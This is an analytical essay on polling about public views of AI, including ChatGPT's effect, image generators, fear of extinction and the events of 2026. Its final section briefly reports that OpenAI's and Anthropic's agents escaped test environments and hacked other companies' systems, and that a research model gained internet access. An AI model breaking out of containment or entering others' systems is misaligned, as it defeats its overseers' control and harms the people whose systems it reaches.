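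The "after" waves have the same problem. The earliest took place in April 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March and the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter that month calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. By the time the Swiss researchers ran their survey again in July, prominent scientists had also warned that AI could cause human extinction.

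Each study also has only one survey wave from before the release, so none of them can show whether opinions were already changing. The steady rise in support for a ban on sentient AI suggests that some were.

The surveys suggest that most Americans didn't change their views through using ChatGPT themselves. Even at the end of 2024, only 29% of the national AIMS sample reported ever having had a conversation with a robot or AI. 48% reported no experience with AI at all, though many of them will have used it without noticing. Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) found that American adults' knowledge of AI, and their sense of how often they dealt with it, had hardly changed in two years. But AIMS respondents reported significantly more exposure to stories and news about AI in 2023 than in 2021.

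Swiss respondents had more direct experience with ChatGPT. By August 2023, 45% had tried it and only 4% had never heard of it. But news coverage of AI also grew in Switzerland, where the share of articles mentioning it roughly tripled.

The wave of products and news that ChatGPT started probably caused much of the change. Separating the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is a bit artificial, since most people who used GPT-4 did so through ChatGPT. The open letters are a more serious rival explanation, especially for the increase in perceived threat, because famous scientists calling for a pause might make people feel that AI may harm them, and it's less obvious that a chatbot writing decent poems would. The belief that AGI is possible is easier to attribute to the products, because they showed what AI could do.

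### From "will be" to "already is"

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how likely AI is to eventually become more intelligent than people. The first poll came four months after ChatGPT's release, so the series can't show the effect of the launch, but it does show what people believed as chatbots became ordinary.

| Date | Respondents | Already more intelligent | Likely to become so | Unlikely |
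|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 6% | 57% | 23% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 13% | 47% | 24% |
| February–March 2026 | 2,177 | 19% | 46% | 23% |

The April 2023 figures come from YouGov's one-day poll, the 2025 ones from YouGov (2025) and the last row from YouGov's survey on technology. The 2026 question asked about "any technology" instead of AI. This may have raised the share saying "already", since a few people might have been thinking of a calculator or a search engine.

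The share who think machines will overtake people at some point, or already have, hardly changed, going from 63% to 60% to 65%. Within that group, answers shifted from "likely" to "already", and the "already" share tripled in three years. Both increases are larger than sampling error would explain, though the second may partly reflect the change in wording.

According to the headline of a related YouGov article, the belief that computers are smarter than humans is twice as common among Americans as it was in 2022, which fits the table. But such shares start low. On the AI question, even after the share who said that it had already happened tripled, four out of five Americans still did not say so.

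Other polls show less dramatic changes over the same period. Gallup (2026) found that Americans increasingly view AI as comparable to people, but not better. Trust in AI also didn't rise with perceptions of its intelligence. YouGov (2026) found that in March 2025, 48% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. A year later, the figures were 47% and 23%.

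Answers to these questions also depend on how people interpret "intelligent". In July 2026 YouGov asked whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. But 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans each rated AI highest when comparing it with the other party's politicians, so some respondents were insulting a politician rather than assessing AI.

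### Did belief follow the evidence?

ChatGPT made AGI, a machine that can do every intellectual task, seem more achievable to the public, and this change was in the direction the evidence supported. ChatGPT showed that a machine could hold a conversation, write an essay and explain a joke, all of which many people had thought of as human abilities. The higher AIMS rating for analytical thinking was also a change in the right direction, for the same reason.

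Approval did not rise with the belief that such AI is feasible. Support for building AGI was flat, support for banning sentient AI grew, and the Swiss became less willing to let existing AI make decisions. A person can learn that something is feasible without liking it more. They may like it less, because it is easy to approve of a machine that one thinks will never exist. These surveys offer little support to companies that expect better products to win the public over to building AGI.

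The size test is harder to apply because nobody asked the public for a superintelligence timeline both before and after ChatGPT. AI researchers brought their date for human-level AI forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The closest public figure is the chance people gave to sentient AI within a century, which rose from 60% to 64%. By Bayes' rule, a rise of that size is the right response to evidence only about 1.2 times as likely if sentient AI is coming as if it isn't. A small change is reasonable for sentience, since a chatbot trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. We can infer little from it about how far the public's beliefs about capability moved.

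The YouGov series gives more reason to doubt that everyone is responding to the evidence. In 2023, about 23% of Americans thought it unlikely that machines would ever become more intelligent than people. Some may have changed their minds in each direction since then, but the share was the same in 2026, even though three years of rapid progress was clear evidence against that view.

One possible explanation is that the sceptics don't count the progress so far as progress towards intelligence. In the July 2026 poll, Americans put AI ahead of people on questions that need factual knowledge (44% to 18%) and slightly ahead on complex reasoning (33% to 28%), but behind on creativity (25% to 37%). Someone who thinks that real intelligence is mostly creativity, and that machines only rearrange what people have made, could have followed every release since ChatGPT and seen no reason to change their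 answer.

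## Image and video generators

Image and video generators turn a written description into a picture or a short film. They seem more likely than any other AI product the public has seen to sway someone who thinks machines can't be intelligent because they can't create anything. But no study has measured whether they changed people's minds about general or superhuman AI. Research on related questions suggests that generated pictures have barely changed what people think of machine intelligence, and have changed what people think of AI as an artist less than one might expect.

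### Releases and attention

OpenAI first showed its image generator DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022. In July, it began inviting a million people from its waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It opened the service to everyone in September, when 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). Two rivals, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, came out in March and August of that year.

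Video took longer. OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. In May 2025, Google's Veo 3 added matching sound.

The biggest surge in use again came from still images. On March 25, 2025, OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw photos and memes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reported that 130 million people made 700 million images with it that week. That is about 100 million images a day, fifty times DALL-E 2's rate in September 2022. Reuters' *Ghibli-style AI art frenzy pushes ChatGPT to record user surge* (2025) reported that the record traffic strained ChatGPT's servers.

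The 2022 image generators drew far less attention to AI than ChatGPT did. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama et al., 2023) tracked how many people in a random sample of tweets used hashtags such as #AI. The number stayed flat until about December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and then rose fast. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern. ChatGPT also attracted 1.75 million tweets in under four months, about twice as many as DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the free generator Craiyon combined had attracted since their releases. These counts miss anyone who posted a picture without naming the tool, but that can't explain why searches stayed flat.

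Image generators still weren't central to how Americans thought of AI in March 2024. When YouGov asked what first came to mind, 9% chose image generation, compared with 21% for robots and 19% for chatbots. Only 10% had used an image generator in the past month.

### How artists reacted

Miyazaki and colleagues used a language model to score how positive each tweet was, then compared tweets about generative AI by people in 30 occupations with their usual tweets. People in most occupations were more positive about generative AI than about other topics. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because companies had trained generative models on artists' work without permission.

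Illustrators who feared losing commissions to a machine must have thought its pictures were good enough for clients, so their anger doesn't show that they thought it was bad at drawing. In *Glaze* (2023), which introduced a tool for protecting artists' styles from imitation, 24% of the artists surveyed thought AI art had already affected their job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years. Professional artists passed the survey around their own groups, so it probably attracted people who were already worried.

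The evidence on whether those fears came true is mixed. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals. Most of them strongly opposed using generative AI, and they reported overwhelmingly negative effects on their workplaces, including fewer job opportunities. But Gallup found that earnings in the American artistic occupations most exposed to generative AI followed about the same trend as earnings in the less exposed ones between 2017 and 2024. Some exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023, though the differences were modest. Both findings could be right, because the earnings data stop before the 2025 wave and an illustrator who loses half their commissions may still count as employed.

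Artists are also less united than the Twitter results suggest. In a survey of about 250 artists reported in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers and 46% saw them as a positive development in art. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some artists held both views.

### Telling generated images from real ones

If people can't tell a generated image from a photograph, that is good evidence of what AI can do. In experiments, people's accuracy has ranged from 54% to about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) averaged 61%, and the best reached only 73%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. The 54% comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025),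 in which Pavão tested 165 people on Midjourney images he had picked for their difficulty.

These results don't establish a trend, because accuracy depends heavily on which images people are shown. In the experiment with 76% accuracy, the share of people who recognised a particular AI image ranged from 32% to 99%, so a researcher could make the public look very bad or very good at spotting AI images by selecting only the hardest or easiest ones.

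People also tend to believe that what they see is real. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants correctly identified roughly 80% of real images, but only 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of AI images of more unusual ones. After participants had seen a few examples, the share of AI images they caught rose from 42% to 56%.

Americans vary a lot in how well they think they can spot AI-generated images and video. In August 2025, 38% told YouGov that they could always or usually tell a photo of a real person from an AI image, and 42% said the same about video. In a Public First poll, 46% were not confident that they could detect AI fakes online. Accuracy of 76% may fairly be called "usually", so many of the confident people could be right about easy images, but the 12% who said "always" are almost certainly wrong. *Can You Trust What You See?*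 (2026), a review of this research, describes a study of social media users that found a pronounced gap between how well people thought they could spot AI content and how well they did.

People are probably overconfident about spotting AI images partly because they rarely learn about their mistakes. Suppose someone scrolls past ten clumsy fakes and ten excellent ones, and spots only the clumsy ones. As far as they know, they caught every fake, and all AI images are clumsy. People can learn what AI can do only from images they know it made, and they often don't recognize the most impressive ones. Everyday exposure could therefore leave people with too low an opinion of the technology.

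### Did pictures change beliefs about machine intelligence?

A few polls happened to ask about machine intelligence before and after a major release. One is YouGov's twice-yearly question on whether robots will become more intelligent than humans. According to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), YouGov put it to about 1,000 American adults in early January 2022, at the end of June 2022 and in early January 2023. Blake Lemoine had claimed that Google's chatbot was sentient just before the June wave, and ChatGPT came out five weeks before the January 2023 wave, so nobody could confidently attribute a change in either wave to image generators.

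YouGov's separate question about AI becoming more intelligent than people is more useful for judging the effect of video generators. In March 2024, 14% of Americans said AI was already more intelligent, 44% thought this was likely to happen and 23% thought it was unlikely. A year later, after Sora's public release, none of these shares had changed by more than 3 percentage points. Video generators may have persuaded some people, but they had no visible effect on the overall shares.

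In another poll, of 2,052 American adults, Public First found that 42% thought recent AI progress had been faster than they expected and only 6% thought it had been slower. The question didn't distinguish image generators from chatbots.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that predates the popular generators. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) told 140 people about an AI system that makes images. A randomly chosen group rated its abilities from 0 to 4 after looking at ten of its paintings, and the rest rated them before seeing any. The average rating for the ability to create art was 2.77 among those who had seen the paintings and 2.38 among those who hadn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Those who had seen the paintings gave lower average ratings for general mental abilities, which included intelligence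 (1.74 versus 1.97), but that difference was not significant.

The paintings may have persuaded people that the system could make art, but there is no sign that they made it seem more intelligent. The experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, and today's generators are far better. The effect on artistic ability also disappeared when Lima and colleagues controlled for how much money each person thought the paintings were worth. That adjustment could have hidden a real effect, because if good pictures persuade people by impressing them, controlling for how impressed they were would remove that effect from the estimate.

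Feelings about AI didn't change much either. Miyazaki and colleagues compared people's tweets about AI in general during the 60 days before and after those people first mentioned a generative AI tool, and found no overall change in how positive the tweets were. Tweets became more positive after people first mentioned Midjourney, and illustrators' tweets became more positive after they first mentioned any of the tools. However, only three of 30 occupations, including illustrators, showed a significant change, and one or two would be expected by chance.

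### Why a picture might persuade differently from text

Generated pictures may be unusually persuasive evidence of what AI can do, because anyone can judge a picture in a second, without the specialist knowledge needed to judge an essay on tax law. Drawing also seems more distinctively human than looking up facts, and many people expected it to be among the last things machines would learn.

A good picture is weak evidence that a model can reason. The 2022 generators learned from huge numbers of captioned images how to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a description. This doesn't require planning or arithmetic, and those models often drew the wrong number of objects. Such generators could exist even if superhuman AI were centuries away. Someone who saw DALL-E 2 and didn't change their timeline may therefore have been reasonable, unless their main argument against superhuman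 AI was that machines couldn't be creative, which DALL-E 2 had undermined. The image generator in ChatGPT is somewhat stronger evidence, since it is part of a language model and can follow more complicated instructions.

The 2025 wave doesn't seem to have improved AI's reputation as an artist, though it should have if pictures are so easy to judge. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that 26% of Americans in March 2024 expected AI to be better than professionals at visual art within a decade. In August 2025, less than five months after the Ghibli craze, the figure was 28%. The difference would have to be about 5 points to stand out from sampling error.

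The August 2025 poll also asked about AI's abilities at the time. On visual art, 20% of Americans said AI was better than professionals, 24% said it was about equal and 42% said it was worse. Only 14% said it was better at writing TV scripts. Seeing so many generated pictures may have raised people's opinion of AI's abilities, but if so, the effect was limited to pictures.

More surprisingly, people didn't expect AI's art to improve much. 35% thought AI would still be worse than professional artists in ten years, only 7 points lower than the share who thought it was worse already. The drop was 12 points for both driving and scientific research. Many respondents seem to think AI art lacks something that better software won't provide.

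Experiments with labels support this explanation. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, people's average impression of a set of artworks was 5.12 when the experimenters credited them to humans and 4.47 when they credited them to AI. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* found that people who felt anxious about AI gave lower ratings to art labeled as AI-made. But when Pew Research Center asked Americans how they would react to learning that AI had created a song they liked, 58% said it would make no difference, while 38% said they would like the song less.

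AI-made pictures can't easily change minds about AI's creativity, because viewers who don't know that AI made a picture may credit a human, and those who do know tend to rate it lower.

Many Americans also think AI is bad for human creativity. In June 2025, 53% told Pew Research Center that AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% said it would improve it. That August, YouGov found that 42% thought AI had been bad for creative culture and 32% thought it had been good. For healthcare, 23% thought it had been bad and 43% thought it had been good. About two in three Americans want humans to make their art, according to Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*. Participants in a small survey described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* were more accepting of AI in art when an artist closely guided it.

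In July 2026, more than four years after DALL-E 2, Americans still rated AI below people on creativity in YouGov's comparison. This doesn't clearly fail the direction test, because people who value art partly because a person made it can accept that AI has improved and still prefer the human artist. But someone who denies that AI has become much better at producing realistic pictures is ignoring the evidence.

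## Fear of extinction since the warnings of 2023

In spring 2023, prominent scientists and technology executives warned twice that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. YouGov began asking Americans about extinction from AI around the same time and has repeated the question since. The share who were concerned fell during 2024, when AI was improving unusually fast, but had returned to about its initial level by spring 2026. Other polls suggest that many concerned people don't think extinction is close, and that some don't expect AI to surpass human intelligence at all.

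### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk, asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs, and machines that might outsmart and replace people.

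The May 30 statement was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could still sign it.

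Most Americans liked the idea of a pause. In a YouGov poll on April 3, 69% supported one after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for it. About a week later, YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of the question. Support was 61% with the original wording, 57% with no arguments and 60% with arguments from both sides, so the arguments seem to have made little difference. YouGov didn't explain in any version that the pause would apply only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so some respondents may have thought the question was about the chatbots they already used.

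### One question over three years

YouGov asks people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Sample (US) | Concerned | Earlier questions, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | Whether AI will outsmart people; the pause |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | How likely humanity is to end; how likely AI is to end it |
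| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | – |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | – |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | 15 possible harms from AI; jobs lost to AI |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | – |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | The same harms; AI consciousness; AI and deadly force |

Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* is a secondary source for the December 2024 figure. The latest survey wave came before the incidents and pauses of autumn 2026.

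YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for samples of 1,100. The same calculation gives about 3 points for the November 2023 poll and 1 point for the much larger April one. The 3-point fall during 2023 could therefore be chance, but the 7-point fall by December 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance would usually produce, but the next wave supports it. The two low waves average 36.5% and the two that followed average 44%, a gap well outside sampling error.

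Changes in the share of people who are unsure hide part of the movement in concern. In the first poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 13% were not sure. That share was 11% in the November poll, published under the same title, and 18% in April 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the concerned share fell from 53% in April 2023 to 48% that November and 43% in March 2025, then rose to 54% in April 2026.

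This series cannot show how much fear the pause letter caused, because YouGov first asked the question twelve days after the letter came out. The extinction statement came out between two waves of the survey, and concern was slightly lower in the second. If the statement frightened people, the effect had mostly worn off within six months.

### Why concern fell while AI improved

Americans' concern about extinction fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025. AI progress sped up in the middle of that period, around April 2024, by Epoch's measure. Americans became only slightly more doubtful about AI's potential over the same period, with the share who thought AI would overtake people, or already had, falling by 3 points.

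Less concern could still have been reasonable, because the danger depends on how well people can control AI as well as on how capable it is. Someone who had expected GPT-4's successors to cause a disaster had reason to worry somewhat less after 2024 passed without one. But those systems were far from superhuman, and YouGov's question doesn't specify a time period. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about what much more powerful machines would eventually do, so it doesn't seem enough to justify the fall in concern.

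Changes in the sample probably don't explain it either. YouGov surveyed all adults in the first poll and only citizens in several later ones, but the second April 2023 poll was also limited to citizens and gave the same 46%. All the samples came from the same opt-in panel.

Question order is a more plausible explanation, but it is unlikely to account for the low figure in March 2025. Respondents had just read a list of fifteen harms that AI might cause, which should have made them more concerned, if anything. An earlier change in question order also left concern unchanged. After critics pointed out that respondents to the first poll had just read about "profound risks to society and humanity", YouGov moved the pause question to after the extinction question. It also added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. Because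 YouGov made these changes together, their effects could have cancelled out.

Familiarity may also have made people less afraid, as they began using chatbots for homework and recipes, but concern rose again as use continued to grow. The share who used AI tools at least daily rose from 12% in March 2025 to 18% in April 2026. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age explains some of this gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. But in December 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more concerned than average, at 49%.

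The remaining explanation is that attention faded. The pause letter was in the news in April 2023, which gave people a fresh reason to think about AI as a threat to humanity, and by late 2024 they had less reason to. The 8-point drop in support for a pause within about a week fits this explanation, although only about a third of the second sample saw the original wording, so the drop is barely larger than chance. But extinction concern stayed level that week and was only slightly lower seven months later. Fading attention seems the most likely explanation for the fall, mainly because the others fit worse. A proper test would need regular measurements of how much people had heard about extinction from AI.

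### Why concern rose again

The polls don't support the idea that fear rose after March 2025 because people noticed AI getting better. In April 2026, YouGov found that 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so, 6 points fewer than in March 2025. Only 10% said it already was. A month earlier, 19% had said so about "any technology", so the apparent tripling since 2023 in the share who think AI is already more intelligent probably came largely from the change in wording.

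Americans became more afraid of AI without expecting more from it. Their forecasts for particular skills also fell. In August 2025, 57% told YouGov that AI would be better than professional translators within a decade, compared with 45% in April 2026. For software, the share fell from 44% to 37%. Question order may explain part of the drop, because the first survey asked about the future before the present and the second did the reverse. Opinions of AI's present ability at both tasks rose by 5 points, which is within sampling error.

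Fear of extinction has moved more closely with people's general view of AI. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025 and 46% in April 2026. The share concerned about extinction in those months was 36%, 37%, 43% and 45%. Results from Pew Research Center (2026), which uses a probability sample, also suggest that general views levelled off after June 2025. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50% that month and 52% a year later.

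While concern about extinction rose, American workers' worry about their own jobs barely changed. The share worried that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry even fell for a while, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, though concern about extinction had risen by then.

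The worries that grew most were less about money than about human oversight and mental health. In YouGov's surveys, the share of people very concerned about AI reducing human oversight of decisions rose from 47% in March 2025 to 57% in April 2026, and concern about damage to mental health rose as much. Losing oversight of AI is a large part of what the signatories of the 2023 letter feared, so some of the rise in extinction concern may reflect a real worry about control. But the surveys can't show whether that worry made people more afraid of extinction, or whether a generally darker view of AI raised both.

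### What "concerned" measures

AI is one possible cause of human extinction, so a person shouldn't think extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from any cause at all. Yet in the second April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov noted that naming a cause seems to make people more likely to say they are concerned. A similar pattern appeared in early 2026, when 41% told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, even though that category includes nuclear weapons.

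Some respondents will express concern about almost any disaster a pollster names. In the April 2023 poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, but 25% were as concerned about an alien invasion doing so, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes on the list. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, made a more basic criticism. People who say they are "very concerned" about extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly choose "very concerned", because 1% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. Another person might think extinction is fairly likely but a thousand years away, and not be concerned at all.

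Rethink Priorities therefore polled 2,444 American adults that April, asking separately about the likelihood of extinction and about everyday worry. Its results were much less dramatic than YouGov's.

| Question in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end it, no deadline | YouGov | 44% |
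| Worry a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects in daily life | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

The criticism of the word "concerned" is right in principle, but it can't explain most of the gap, because when YouGov asked directly about likelihood, the result was only 2 points lower. The deadlines probably matter more, since the share more than doubled when Rethink Priorities extended the period from 10 to 50 years. The answer options matter too. A person who thinks there is a small but real chance of extinction might pick "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale but "slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities' scale, which didn't count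 towards the 22%.

Rethink Priorities' figures may also be a bit low. It recruited respondents on Prolific, whose users tend to see less risk in AI than other Americans do, and its weighting may not have removed that difference. Respondents may also have hidden their fears to avoid sounding foolish. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who thought so themselves, so there is little sign that respondents were hiding much fear.

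In the same survey, people's everyday worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to be harmful overall than with expecting extinction or superhuman intelligence. This fits the later YouGov waves, in which concern about extinction rose and fell with people's general view of AI.

Extinction has remained a low priority even for people who think it is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters surveyed put AI among their two most important issues, and almost everyone who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. The title overstates this result, since people can care about issues outside their top two and can reasonably put immediate needs such as rent ahead of a distant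 extinction. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of voters expect AI to kill everyone soon and still consider two other issues more important. Many of them probably have a distant possibility in mind, or haven't thought about it much.

Relatively few people also pick AI when they have to choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% named robots or AI, compared with 55% who named nuclear war and 11% who named the bees dying out.

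### Never smarter than us, but likely to destroy us

Extinction polls need careful reading, and the clearest sign of this is a survey from October 2025. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true, and a majority thought each one was likely.

| Prediction | Likely |
|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
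| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Since 61% and 53% add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have said both that AI will likely never surpass human intelligence and that it will likely destroy humanity. The overlap could be as high as 53%. Even if sampling error made both figures 3 points too high, the overlap would still be at least 8%.

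These two answers don't strictly conflict. AI could help a terrorist design a virus, or cause a nuclear war through a false alarm, without being smarter than people. Some respondents may also have understood "destroy humanity" as destroying what makes life human, such as friendship or meaningful work. But at least 24% said it was likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control, and those beliefs are harder to reconcile. Millions of AIs, each no smarter than a person, might together be too much for people to manage, but few respondents probably had that in mind.

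A more ordinary explanation is that people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Respondents also had no "not sure" option, so those without an opinion had to pick a side. The statement about never surpassing humans contained a second claim, that AI would keep improving, and someone confident of that might have agreed for that reason alone.

Answers to a differently worded question show how much this matters. When YouGov asked in April 2026 how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, 27% said it was unlikely and 19% weren't sure. Even if everyone who was unsure leaned towards "never", the total would be 46%, 15 points below the 61% in the Yahoo poll. Opinion may have shifted a little in the five months between the polls, but probably not by that much.

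To correct roughly for people's tendency to agree, suppose that it raised the 61% and the 64% by the same amount, and that the two predictions are opposites, which is nearly true. The two figures should then add up to 100%, but they add up to 125%, so each is about 12.5 points too high. After the correction, about 52% of Americans expected AI to match people at every intellectual task, close to the 54% in YouGov's 2026 poll. Taking the same amount off the 53% who thought AI would destroy humanity would leave about 40%. This is only a guess, because the survey didn't test how many people would also agree with an opposite statement, such as "humanity will survive AI".

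Agreeing with several statements about AI can be reasonable. YouGov (2026) showed Americans five remarks about AI, adapted from Pope Leo XIV and from leaders and critics of the industry, and majorities agreed with most of them. For example, 83% agreed that AI can't know what love or friendship means, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they don't abandon human relationships. A person can easily believe both. But when two statements are close to opposites, a majority for one of them is weak evidence that the public believes it. Pollsters could largely avoid this problem by asking people to choose between the two or say they don't know.

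## The incidents, pauses and proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of tests and hacked into other systems, and leading AI companies paused or delayed some of their work. That autumn, American polls found widespread fear that AI could harm or even destroy humanity. But the clearest rise in negative views of AI came before the summer, and pollsters have hardly asked about the mathematics.

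### What people could have heard

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported the result in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. On October 26, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

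OpenAI said that its agents had escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December.

In September, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

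The companies also paused or delayed some of their own work. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, so polls taken before then can reflect it only if people had heard about it elsewhere. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

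An event can affect a poll only if people could have heard of it before their interview. The table lists the news alongside the dates of the main polls. Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Gallup (with Bentley University) repeated questions from earlier surveys. Politico, CBS News, the Associated Press (with the research organization NORC) and ABC News (with the Washington Post and Ipsos) polled in September or October.

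| 2026 | News | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | – | Annenberg (February 17–March 20); Quinnipiac (March 19–23) |
| May | AI disproves Erdős's conjecture | Gallup (May 4–11) |
| June–August | OpenAI's agents escape a test; OpenAI announces its first pause (August 18) | Annenberg (June 16–July 19) |
| Early to mid-September | Researcher quits Anthropic; company leaders call for a slowdown | Politico (13–15); Reuters/Ipsos (17–20); CBS (published on the 18th) |
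| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI's second pause | AP-NORC (September 24–28); Quinnipiac (published September 30) |
| October | Hundreds of mathematical results (6); local smoothing (26) | Navigator (1–5); ABC/Post/Ipsos (9–13) |
| November | Riemann hypothesis; Anthropic's delay (30) | One YouGov question on mathematics (21) |

Interviews for every poll below ended by October 13, so none of the results reflects the Riemann hypothesis or Anthropic's delay. The slump in AI shares also came too late to have affected the results much. The Nasdaq set a record in October and fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

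### The clearest rise came before the summer

Americans were already becoming more negative about AI before the disclosures and warnings. The best evidence comes from questions that a pollster repeated with the same wording.

| What respondents expected or believed | 2025 | February–May 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | 53% (September) |
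| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% | 70% | – |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% | 39% | – |
| AI will reduce US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73% | 79% | – |
| AI will affect the US negatively over ten years (Annenberg) | – | 42% | 39% (June–July) |

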